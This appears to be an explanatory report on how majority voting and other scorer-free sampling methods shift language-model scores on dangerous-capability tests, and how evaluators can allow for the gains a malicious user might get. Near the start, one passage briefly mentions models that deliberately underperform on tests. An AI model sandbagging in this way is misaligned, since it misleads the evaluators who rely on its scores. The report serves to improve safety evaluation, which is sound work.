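# How much repeated sampling without a scorer can raise dangerous-capability scores, and how evaluators can allow for it

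## What does a test miss when it scores one answer per question?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer technical questions in most sciences, and some of their answers could help a person make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and government institutes therefore run dangerous-capability tests, often before a model's release. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or exercises and marks the results. The evaluator then compares the score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a developer's or regulator's rules require stronger safeguards.

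The biology and chemistry tests consist largely of multiple-choice and short-answer questions that a computer can mark. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) reviewed what eight AI companies do and found three public tests in common use. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 408 on chemistry, many of which struck the reviewers as science-quiz material. LAB-Bench covers the ordinary work of a biology researcher, and in one part the model has to spot errors that the designers planted in published laboratory protocols. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions on how to rescue difficult laboratory procedures that have gone wrong. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on the questions in their own specialities. Cyber tests, by contrast, are usually hacking exercises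 that end in something checkable, such as a working exploit or a secret string recovered from a protected machine.

A low score on these tests supports the argument that a model cannot give serious help with dangerous tasks, because it fails at tasks that are similar or easier. Ho and Berg accept roughly this reasoning for biology. They regard a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score as ambiguous, because the questions leave out so much of the practical work. Anthropic reasoned similarly in 2025, when it turned on stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk level in question.

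The argument also assumes that a malicious user could not get a much higher score out of the same model than the evaluator did. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model may fail a task when the evaluator has tested it badly. They conclude that, for misuse, evaluators have to be better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do. In their main example, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one class of memory error. With better software around the model, the figure rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. This gives an idea of how far off a first measurement can be, although GPT-4 Turbo is an old OpenAI model, most of the increase came from the new software,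 and the rise from 71% to 100% relied on being able to see whether an exploit worked.

Evaluators use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's best performance. In *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) includes generating several answers and choosing the best among the usual techniques. It also notes that malicious actors differ widely in technical skill and access to computing power. Repeated sampling requires little skill or computing power. The simplest version is to send the same question twenty times and count how often each answer appears.

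Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most that people could achieve by working on or with a model, for instance through clever prompting or further training. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if an unusual input in real use unlocked behaviour that never appeared in testing. The standard worry here is a model that deliberately underperforms on tests. The two kinds use overlapping techniques but need different evidence. Drawing many answers and voting on them is human-bounding, since a person decides to do it and the model need not be hiding anything.

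Redwood Research considers human-bounding elicitation the easier of the two kinds to assess, at least while the model and its surroundings stay fixed. The evaluator asks whether the testing team is more capable than the people it stands in for. In Redwood's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. But the comparison covers only what the contractors actually do. If they record one answer per question and the lone user records twenty, the user may do better without any special skill. For the other kind of elicitation, Redwood accepts some shortfall so long as a safety margin covers it. Evaluators can do the same here by requiring a gap between the measured score and the capability threshold before ruling the capability out.

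### How a model arrives at an answer

A model can give different answers to the same question because it computes a set of probabilities. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and a separate procedure picks one. That token is added to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one.

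*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares picking a token to throwing a dart at a random point on a line of length one. The line is divided into one piece per candidate token, each as long as that token's probability. A token with probability 0.45 covers 45% of the line and is picked in 45% of throws.

Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step, with no randomness. Sampling draws a token at random, and temperature, a number that the user or provider sets, changes the probabilities before the draw. The procedure raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, two tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 move to about 0.69 and 0.31. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token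 approaches one, and sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so its answer is not necessarily the model's most likely answer or its best one. If a model can begin a solution in three ways, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and only the first leads to a wrong answer, greedy decoding is wrong every time, while a random sample is right 60% of the time. But if a solution takes twenty steps, the model gives the right token a probability of 0.95 at each step, and any wrong token makes the answer wrong, then greedy decoding is always right, while a random sample is right only 36% of the time (0.95 multiplied by itself twenty times).

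### Which score is the baseline?

Both situations occur in practice, so a model has at least two "one-answer" scores. One is its greedy score, and the other is its single-sample accuracy, the average score of one answer drawn at random. Song, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured both in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*. They drew 32 samples per question on a multiple-choice knowledge test (MMLU-Redux) and 128 on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval), at a temperature of 1.

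| Model and test | Greedy score (%) | Single-sample accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, GSM8K | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Qwen2-7B, HumanEval | 67.7 | 48.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, MMLU-Redux | 47.8 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, MMLU-Redux | 82.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, HumanEval | 89.6 | 84.1 |

Greedy decoding usually scored higher than single samples, by a wide margin for small models on mathematics and code and by much less on multiple-choice questions. On one GSM8K question, Qwen2-7B gave the right answer under greedy decoding but a wrong one in 89% of its samples. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. If a method of combining samples brought Qwen2-7B to 80% on GSM8K, its score would be 8 points above single-sample accuracy but 3.5 points below greedy decoding.

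Those models date from 2024, and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, behave differently. Under greedy decoding, they tend to repeat the same passage until they reach their output limit. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, tested open models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. The small model OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its greedy responses, against 4% for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it had learned to imitate. The small model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. If the same holds for hard science questions, a greedy score could understate a reasoning model's ability on the most demanding parts of a dangerous-capability test.

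Developers of these models have mostly moved to sampling. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that greedy decoding increased repetition and made scores vary considerably between versions of the model. It instead averaged between 4 and 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6, and reported majority-vote results on one mathematics test separately. *A State-Transition Framework for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) also found higher scores at 0.6 than under greedy decoding, mainly because repetition fell. Providers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, according to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026). Sampling does make scores noisy. *Light-R1* (2025), which describes another reasoning model, reports that scores for the same model differed by more than 3 points between runs with 16 or fewer samples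 per question, while the deviation with 64 samples was around 1 point.

Outside evaluators cannot request greedy decoding from some commercial models. The October entries in Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) warn that setting the temperature of Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error. LiteLLM, a tool for connecting to many providers' models, documents the same for any non-default temperature on Claude Fable 5.1, and a user in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5 models* quotes an error message that allows only the default of 1. For such models, single-sample accuracy at the provider's setting is the baseline that evaluators and users share.

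Even at temperature zero, a model can answer the same prompt differently. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026) recounts an experiment by the company Thinking Machines, in which 1,000 identical requests to a large Qwen model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts. The texts varied because the server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch slightly alters the arithmetic. When the engineers removed that dependence, all 1,000 texts were identical.

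### What the user needs in order to choose

AISI refers to choosing the best of several answers without saying who or what chooses. Making that choice is the practical difficulty for a malicious user. Scorer-free methods need only the model. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, the user draws several answers and keeps the most common one. In self-judging, the same model compares its samples and picks one. Likelihood reranking keeps the sample that scores highest under the model's own probabilities. In answer aggregation, the model reads several of its samples and writes a new answer.

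Other methods need outside help, such as a separate model trained to score answers or a real check, like running a program to see whether it works. Hacking tasks can often be checked this way, but answers about growing a virus seldom can be without a laboratory experiment, so scorer-free methods deserve particular attention in biology and chemistry. An answer key is a perfect check, but only the evaluator has one. Song and colleagues cite a case in which Llama-2-7B, a small model, reached 97.7% on GSM8K when researchers took the best of 256 samples per question. A user who did not already know the answers could not have picked out those samples.

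Consider a multiple-choice question that a model answers A in 40% of samples, B in 35% and C in 25%.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | The model | A, B or C, with chances of 40%, 35% and 25% |
| Greedy decoding | The model, with temperature control | Nearly always the same answer, which the percentages do not reveal |
| Majority voting | The model | A, given enough samples |
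| Self-judging | The model | Whichever sample the model prefers |
| Likelihood reranking | The model and its token probabilities | The answer in the single most probable text |
| Answer aggregation | The model | A new answer, possibly one that no sample gave |
| Trained scorer | A second model | The sample that the scorer rates highest |
| Real check | A way to test answers | The correct answer, if any sample contains it |

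Likelihood reranking and voting can produce different answers. The samples that end in A may use hundreds of different wordings, each of them rare, while many of those that end in B share one stock explanation. Likelihood reranking then returns B because that explanation is the most probable single text, even though A is the more common answer.

Whether repeated sampling helps the user depends on which answer is correct. If it is A, one random sample is right 40% of the time, and a vote over many samples is almost always right. If it is B, voting lowers the chance of a correct answer from 35% to almost zero. If it is C, voting also fails, but a user with a reliable way to check answers would find C among ten samples about 94% of the time.

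On a test made up entirely of such questions, single-sample accuracy is 38.5% if A is correct on 70% of the questions and B on the rest. If the capability threshold is 50%, the evaluator places the model below it, but a user who votes scores about 70%. If the proportions are swapped, single-sample accuracy falls only slightly, to 36.5%, but the user who votes scores only about 30%. An evaluator with one answer per question would see almost the same score in both cases and could not tell which of the two models they had tested.

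## When does majority voting raise a score, and when does it lower it?

Majority voting keeps the most common final answer, and ties need an arbitrary rule, such as a random pick. The method counts identical answers, so it suits questions that end in an option letter, a number or a short name. Two written laboratory plans will almost never match word for word, so a user cannot simply count matching plans.

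Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 under the name self-consistency. In their best-known result, cited in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Google's PaLM-540B model scored 56.5% on the school mathematics test GSM8K with one chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a majority vote over 40 chains. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported a similar jump for Minerva, another Google model, from 26.5% to 42.0% on harder mathematics problems. Minerva's voting score soon levelled off as the number of samples grew, while its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, kept rising.

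The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also states that accuracy rises steadily with the number of samples, but this holds only for some questions.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. With an odd number of votes n, the vote is right whenever more than half of the samples are right. Its accuracy is therefore the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

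V(n) = the sum, for k from (n+1)/2 to n, of C(n,k) × p^k × (1−p)^(n−k)

Here C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k samples out of n. For three votes the formula reduces to p³ + 3p²(1−p).

| Votes | Accuracy if p = 60% | Accuracy if p = 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

At exactly 50%, voting changes nothing.

To see where the gains and losses come from, suppose the user already has n votes and draws two more. The result can change only if one answer leads by a single vote and both new votes go to the other. The chance that this turns a wrong result into a right one, minus the chance of the reverse, is

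V(n+2) − V(n) = C(n,m) × [p(1−p)]^m × (2p−1), where m = (n+1)/2.

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below, so each extra pair of votes raises accuracy in the first case and lowers it in the second. The middle factor shrinks as votes are added, and it shrinks faster the further p is from one half, so accuracy levels off after fewer votes when p is close to 0 or 1.

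### Several possible answers, and the voting limit

When there are more than two answers, the correct one can win with less than half of the samples. If it appears in 40% of samples and three rivals appear in 20% each, the vote's accuracy rises towards 100% as samples are added. If it appears in 30% and a single rival in 45%, accuracy falls towards zero. The change can be slow at first. In the 40% case, voting over three samples with random tie-breaking raises accuracy only to about 45%.

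The reason is the law of large numbers. As the user draws more samples, each answer's share of them approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. With enough samples, the most probable answer almost always wins, which *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves for any finite set of answers. Apart from exact ties, the chance that the vote gets a question right approaches either 100% or 0%. The score on the whole test approaches the voting limit, which is the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct. *Best-of-∞* (Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada, 2025) studies the same limit and shows that the number of votes needed to find the most probable answer grows roughly with the inverse square of its lead over the runner-up. A lead of 5 percentage points takes about four times as many votes as a lead of 10.

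If p is the chance that a single sample is correct, then with enough samples voting adds 1 − p to the score on a question where the correct answer is the most common, and subtracts p on any other question. The test score changes by the average of these gains and losses. A correct answer that loses the vote never has more than half of the samples, so voting lowers the score on such a question by at most 50 points. On a four-option test, the correct answer can win with just over 25% of the samples, so voting can raise the score on a question by almost 75 points. Voting can therefore lower accuracy on most questions and still raise the average.

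The effect of majority voting depends largely on how often wrong answers agree. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, estimated the chance that two wrong samples for the same question give the same answer, using two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. On problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where the answer is a whole number below 1,000, the chance was between 10% and 26%. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics questions with four options each, it was between 61% and 77%. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two would match only a third of the time. A multiple-choice question therefore tends to have one especially common wrong answer, and the correct answer needs a larger share of the samples to win the vote. Wrong answers vary more on short-answer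 questions, so voting can select the correct answer even when the model gives it fairly rarely.

A user can make samples more varied, such as by rewording the question each time. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) explains why this helps more reliably when the user can check answers than when they take a majority vote. A user who can check answers needs only one correct sample. Voting improves only if the correct answer moves up the ranking of most frequent answers, and extra variety can also push it down.

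### How a whole test can rise and then fall

Majority voting raises the score on some questions in a test and lowers it on others, and these gains and losses appear at different rates as the number of samples grows. For example, on a test with two possible answers per question, a model might be right 90% of the time on half of the questions and 45% of the time on the other half.

| Votes per question | Questions at 90% | Questions at 45% | Whole test |
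|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 67.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 40.7% | 69.9% |
| 25 | 100.0% | 30.6% | 65.3% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 15.6% | 57.8% |
| No limit | 100.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |

After five votes, accuracy on the easy questions has almost no room left to rise, but accuracy on the close questions keeps falling for hundreds of votes, so the score on the whole test drops from about 70% towards 50%.

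Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, worked out when this happens for tests with two groups of questions. The score rises and then falls if the model's chance of answering correctly is further from 50% on the questions voting gets right than on those it gets wrong, and if the first extra votes raise the score on balance. The printed theorem reverses the condition on the share of easy questions, so the version here follows the formula in the proof. Their formula for the number of votes at the peak gives 4.1 for the test above, and the best odd number is five.

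The opposite case matters more for ruling out a dangerous ability. If the model is right 55% of the time on half of the questions and 10% of the time on the other half, it scores 32.5% with one sample per question and 30.1% with five votes. An evaluator who stopped at five votes would conclude that voting lowers the score. But the score rises to 34.7% with 25 votes and about 42% with 101, and it approaches 50% as more votes are added.

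Chen and colleagues found curves that rise and then fall in real data too, when they ran GPT-3.5, a now very old OpenAI model, on several multiple-choice tests. The voting score followed this pattern on 500 fact-checking questions with four possible verdicts, as they increased the samples per question from 2 to 1,000. On one question the model gave the correct verdict in 67% of samples, so more votes made that verdict more likely to win. On another it gave the correct verdict in 34% of samples and a wrong one in 56%, so a vote over many samples was always wrong. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that more samples do not guarantee a better vote in the worst case, even if an accurate scoring model weights the votes.

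A large drop requires a particular mix of questions, though, and seems uncommon with newer models. Komiyama and colleagues found that the voting score of GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, rose between 10 and 100 samples on all four mathematics and science tests they plotted.

### What happens on hard science questions

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) studied the effect of voting on single questions as well as on averages. He drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, at a temperature of 0.7, from two small non-reasoning models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. For each question he compared the expected accuracy of one sample with that of a 64-sample vote, and counted a "backfire" whenever the vote was less accurate.

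| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, one sample | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Average score, 64 votes | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions where voting backfired | 56.6% | 65.7% |
| Backfires in biology (19 questions) | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Backfires in chemistry (93 questions) | 66.7% | 68.8% |
| Backfires in physics (86 questions) | 50.0% | 67.4% |

Majority voting lowered both models' accuracy on most questions but raised their average accuracy. Some of the losses were potentially very small, since a question that drops from 3% to zero counts as worse just as one that drops from 45% to zero does. The largest loss on a single question was 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gain was 66 points for Qwen and 70 for Llama.

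The high backfire rates are largely due to the low scores. Qwen's most common answer was correct on only 73 of the 198 questions, and voting pulls accuracy towards zero on the rest. Any model that is right about a third of the time will probably have a similarly high backfire rate. The average matters more for a test score, and it rose by 2.7 points for Qwen and 4 for Llama. The backfire rate matters to someone who needs the answer to one particular hard question, because voting is then more likely to hurt than to help.

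Even the average gains differed between sets of questions. Bahuguna formed his hypotheses on 47 questions and tested them on the other 151. The backfire rates persisted on the test questions, at 60.3% for Qwen and 65.6% for Llama. But Qwen's average score on those questions was 31.8% with or without voting, so its whole gain came from the 47, which were easier. Llama's average rose from 25.2% to 30.5% on the 151 and hardly changed on the 47. A gain that an evaluator measures on a few dozen questions may not appear on another few dozen.

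Voting did worst in chemistry for both models, which may matter for tests of dangerous knowledge. But the results cannot show that voting is safer to ignore in chemistry than in biology, because there were only 19 biology questions and the gap between the models there was a single question. Bahuguna does not try to explain the pattern.

Bahuguna also found that these questions had the mixture of difficulty that Chen and colleagues describe, with Qwen almost always right or almost always wrong on 45 of the 198. Yet the average score on the 151 test questions moved by only about half a point as the number of votes changed, with no clear rise and fall. He then rebuilt a method for estimating the best number of votes from a few samples. Its advantage over a simpler rule depended on which samples he drew.

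### Can the user tell when to trust a vote?

A user who knew which questions to vote on could do much better than one who votes on everything. Bahuguna used the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question, and reached 48.6% for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama. These figures are somewhat too high because he used the same samples to choose the number and to score it. He estimates the realistic possible gain over a single sample at 10 to 12 points for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama. A malicious user has no answer key, so Bahuguna looked for signals in the model's output that could replace it.

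The most obvious signal is agreement among the samples. Bahuguna's rule drew eight samples and accepted their most common answer if at least 75% of them agreed. Otherwise it drew more and voted over 64. This used about a third fewer samples and scored 36.8% for Qwen and 31.2% for Llama, practically the same as voting over 64 every time. None of the 22 settings he tried did noticeably better. When at least 75% of the 64 samples agreed, Qwen's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, slightly less often than when its samples were widely split. Bahuguna says he has no explanation for this.

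A second rule used entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If the average entropy of four samples was low, the rule accepted their most common answer; otherwise it took a majority vote over 64 samples. This rule also failed to beat plain voting, and this time Bahuguna found the cause. Only one of the about 600 tokens in a typical response was the answer, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the prose was.

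He therefore measured the model's confidence at the point where it gave its answer. He drew another 64 samples per question from Qwen and compared the probability of the option letter it chose with that of the next most likely letter. He then looked at samples that disagreed with the majority on their question, using 69 questions he had kept out of all earlier analysis. If the model had been unsure in these samples, the two probabilities should have been close, but in the median case the chosen letter was at least 780 million times more probable than the next most likely one.

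This margin was slightly informative when Bahuguna compared different questions. The chosen letter was more than about 22,000 times as probable as its rival in 82.0% of correct samples and 76.2% of incorrect ones. But correct samples had no detectable advantage within a single question, which is the comparison a user needs when choosing between conflicting answers. Bahuguna interprets this to mean that the model's reasoning determines the answer before the model writes the final letter. He did not build a selection rule from the margin, so a better use of it might still work.

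Althoubi tried a wider range of methods on eight open models and five tests. These methods always held a vote, but gave more weight to samples with stronger signs of confidence, such as higher token probabilities or shorter responses. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and test beat plain majority voting by a statistically significant margin after correcting for the number of comparisons. Weighted and plain voting chose the same answer in 98.5% of cases. Evaluators can probably use plain voting to represent all such weighted methods, though the experiment did not cover methods that discard doubtful samples before the vote.

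### Reasoning models

Bahuguna's two models are far weaker than the models evaluators now test, and Llama's single-sample score was barely above the 25% expected from guessing. He tried to repeat the study on three reasoning models through a commercial service but could not do so within his budget. One was unavailable, and the other two often ran out of output tokens before giving an answer. Other researchers have run open reasoning models on the same questions and usually found larger gains in the average score.

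Komiyama and colleagues drew at least 80 samples per question from each of six such models on GPQA Diamond and used them to estimate single-sample accuracy and the voting limit.

| Model | Single-sample accuracy | Voting limit | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 64.2% | 72.2% | 8.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 65.8% | 72.7% | 6.9 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 58.4% | 62.6% | 4.2 |
| MetaStone-S1-32B | 67.0% | 70.7% | 3.7 |
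| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 66.1% | 69.2% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 72.0% | 73.2% | 1.2 |

Three of these models start within two points of each other, at 64% to 66%, but gain between 3 and 8 points, so the single-sample score is a poor guide to how much voting will add. The researchers removed responses from which they could not extract an answer, which inflates the scores of some weaker models. On the 30 short-answer problems of AIME 2025, eleven models gained between 4 and 23 points. That fits with wrong answers varying more on such problems, though the figures are rough because each problem is worth more than 3 points.

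To see what reasoning itself changes, Althoubi used the two Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a chain of thought. Reasoning had two opposite effects. The models' wrong answers became more alike: on GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong samples agreed rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model and from 61% to 74% for the larger. This makes a wrong majority harder to overturn. But the models were also wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct fell from 47% to 34% for the smaller model and from 39% to 27% for the larger. (These shares are not backfire rates, because a correct answer can win the vote with less than half of the samples.)

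Across all eight of Althoubi's models, majority voting over eight answers raised GPQA Diamond scores by an average of 5.3 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for the others. On MATH-500, an easier test of mathematics, reasoning models gained only 1.1 points, because they already scored about 95%, while the others gained 3.5. In both groups, voting removed about a quarter of the errors.

*Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) similarly argues that modern models in general solve many problems reliably on the first attempt, so voting is worth the extra samples only on difficult ones. Dangerous-capability tests often consist of difficult questions, so small gains on easy mathematics are a poor reason to skip voting on them.

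All of these open models have at most 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the best commercial models are much stronger. There is less evidence on commercial models, and most of it concerns agreement between samples. Althoubi cites a study by Ding (2026) in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is approximate because the data came from students' separate runs. Ding also found that the majority answer's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% when the options were reshuffled, which suggests that part of the agreement came from a bias towards certain positions in the list. Bahuguna cites work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which answered about nine in ten financial questions correctly. When the researchers reworded each question several times, 60% of the errors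 came from questions that the models answered almost the same way every time. Voting cannot correct such errors, so a strong model may gain little from it even where it still makes mistakes.

Beyond a moderate number of votes, additional samples seem to raise the score less. Ma and Zhang (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 150 recent competition problems in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* Going from 8 to 16 votes changed the score from 78.0% to 81.3% for GPT-OSS-20B, from 84.0% to 84.2% for Qwen3-30B, and from 71.3% to 69.6% for an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With 150 problems, changes of this size could easily be due to chance. Across the three models, the 16-sample vote was right in 78.4% of cases. In 43% of the cases where it was wrong, at least one of the 16 samples had the correct answer.

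## What can a model gain by judging, ranking or merging its own samples?

Majority voting cannot help with free-form answers such as laboratory protocols or computer programs, or with questions where a wrong answer is the most common one. The other scorer-free methods, which rank, judge or merge samples, may still help in both cases. They differ in what the user must be able to see and in how much work they add after the user draws n samples.

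| Method | Access | Added work |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood reranking | Probability of each token in the answer | Almost none |
| Self-certainty | Probability of every token in the vocabulary, at each step | Almost none |
| Voting weighted by the model's confidence | Text, or the probability of one token | One short question per sample |
| Universal self-consistency | Text | One call that reads all samples |
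| Scoring samples one at a time | Text | n calls |
| Pairwise comparison | Text | Usually n to 3n calls, each reading two samples |
| Answer aggregation | Text | One call for a single merge, about 150 for ten rounds with 16 samples |

The text-only methods work with any chatbot. The others usually require an open model, because many commercial services reveal few token probabilities or none.

### What a useful judgement has to do

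Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question in 20% of samples and one particular wrong answer in 50%. A vote over many samples picks that wrong answer. If the user instead asks the model to accept or reject each sample, it accepts 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 samples, it accepts 16 of the 20 right answers and 24 of the 80 wrong ones. A random pick from those 40 is right 40% of the time, twice as often as a random sample. If the model also accepted 80% of the wrong answers, the pick would be right 20% of the time, the same as a random sample.

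In general, judging multiplies the odds of a right answer by the ratio of the two acceptance rates. Here the ratio is 80 to 30, or about 2.7, so the odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3.

The user could also hold a vote among the accepted samples. If the model accepts every wrong answer at the same rate, the common wrong answer keeps 15 of its 50 samples and narrowly loses to the right answer, which has 16. With 60 samples to start, it would keep 18 and win. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) proves a similar result for questions with two possible answers. The paper's method cuts off each chain of reasoning partway, has the model finish it again, and gives more weight to answers that reappear. The weighted vote can find a right answer that plain voting misses if right answers reappear more often than wrong ones and the model's accuracy on the question is within a certain range.

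All these methods depend on a signal that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) shows how a confidence score can look good without providing that signal. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% of the time on hard ones, and give every answer the confidence that matches its question type. These scores would be perfectly accurate on average, but they wouldn't help in choosing between two answers to the same question.

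Taubenfeld and colleagues paired right and wrong answers to the same question and counted how often the right one had the higher confidence. Random scores would give a rate of 50%. Across nine open models, the rate was 52.2% for a yes-or-no verdict from the model, 56.1% for a stated confidence from 0 to 100, and 59.0% for the average probability of the response. The highest rate, 62.3%, came from P(True), the probability that the model gives to the token for "correct" when asked to rate its answer. The yes-or-no verdict was the least useful for choosing among samples, even though it had the best match between confidence and accuracy across the whole test.

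### Ranking by token probabilities

The simplest form of likelihood reranking multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a sample and keeps the sample with the highest product. This favours short answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 200-token answer is about 38,000 times less probable than a 100-token one. The usual remedy is to keep the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, which is also the one with the lowest perplexity.

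Averaging can introduce the opposite bias. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, found that averaging favoured longer responses from Llama-3.1-8B and responses that never reached an answer. Some of the unfinished responses were stuck repeating themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict. On a set of recent mathematics problems, the benefit of choosing by perplexity levelled off or shrank beyond 16 samples.

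An older study shows how much the gain depends on the task. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) drew 40 chains of reasoning per question from Falcon-40B and kept the one with the lowest perplexity. Choosing this way instead of at random raised accuracy from 29.2% to 40.5% on the school mathematics test GSM8K, but only from 47.9% to 48.8% on a test of common sense.

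Kang and colleagues proposed self-certainty as a better signal. Instead of looking only at the token that the model wrote, it uses the probabilities of all the tokens that the model could have written at each step:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) × the sum, over all n steps and all V tokens in the vocabulary, of log(V × p)

Here p is the probability of a given token at a given step. The score is zero if the model gives every token the same probability, and it rises as the probabilities become less even. The score showed little bias towards long responses. Kang and colleagues compared it with other methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, and CRUXEval, where the model predicts what a short program will output. The benchmark scores below are percentages for Llama-3.1-8B.

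| Method | MATH, 8 samples | MATH, 64 samples | CRUXEval, 8 samples | CRUXEval, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding (one answer) | 48.0 | 48.0 | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| Universal self-consistency | 54.7 | not reported | 43.8 | 41.3 |
| Sample with highest self-certainty | 54.6 | 56.7 | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Majority voting | 58.6 | 63.4 | 47.6 | 50.4 |
| Voting weighted by self-certainty | 58.9 | 64.1 | 47.9 | 50.9 |

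Choosing the most self-certain sample beat greedy decoding by 5 to 9 points but lost to plain voting, by a margin that grew with more samples. The order was the same for a small reasoning model on mid-level MATH problems, where greedy decoding scored 77.5%, choosing the most self-certain of 64 samples scored 84.1%, and voting among the samples scored 87.6%. So on questions with short answers, a user has little reason to pick a single sample by its probabilities. On code generation, where voting is impossible, self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models that Kang and colleagues tried.

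*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) explains why picking one sample can work worse as the number of samples grows. In a vote, scattered errors cancel out. But a single wrong answer with an unusually high score can mislead a rule that keeps the top-scoring sample, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. In an extreme case, accuracy on MATH fell from 46.9% with 8 samples to 32.9% with 64 when Kang and colleagues chose the answer with the highest average self-certainty, however few samples gave it.

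Weighting votes by confidence avoids this problem, but the main benefit is needing fewer samples. Taubenfeld and colleagues calculate that a model which is right 60% of the time on a two-answer question needs 40 votes to reach 90% accuracy, but fewer than 10 if right answers carry twice the weight of wrong ones. In their experiments, ten samples weighted by P(True) did as well as about 19 with plain voting. Getting P(True) meant adding a prompt of about 20 tokens to each sample and generating one more token. With ten samples for both methods, weighting raised accuracy by only 1.1% in relative terms, which would take a score of 60% to 60.7%.

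Althoubi found no significant improvement over plain voting, but those tests had between 83 and 500 questions each and could have missed a gain this small. Althoubi also found that, in a combination of six signals for Qwen3-8B, a high probability for the final answer predicted a correct answer with reasoning switched off but an error with reasoning switched on. The chain of thought may already have settled the answer before the model states it, which would fit with Bahuguna's finding that the model chooses its option letter with near-total confidence even in samples outvoted by the majority.

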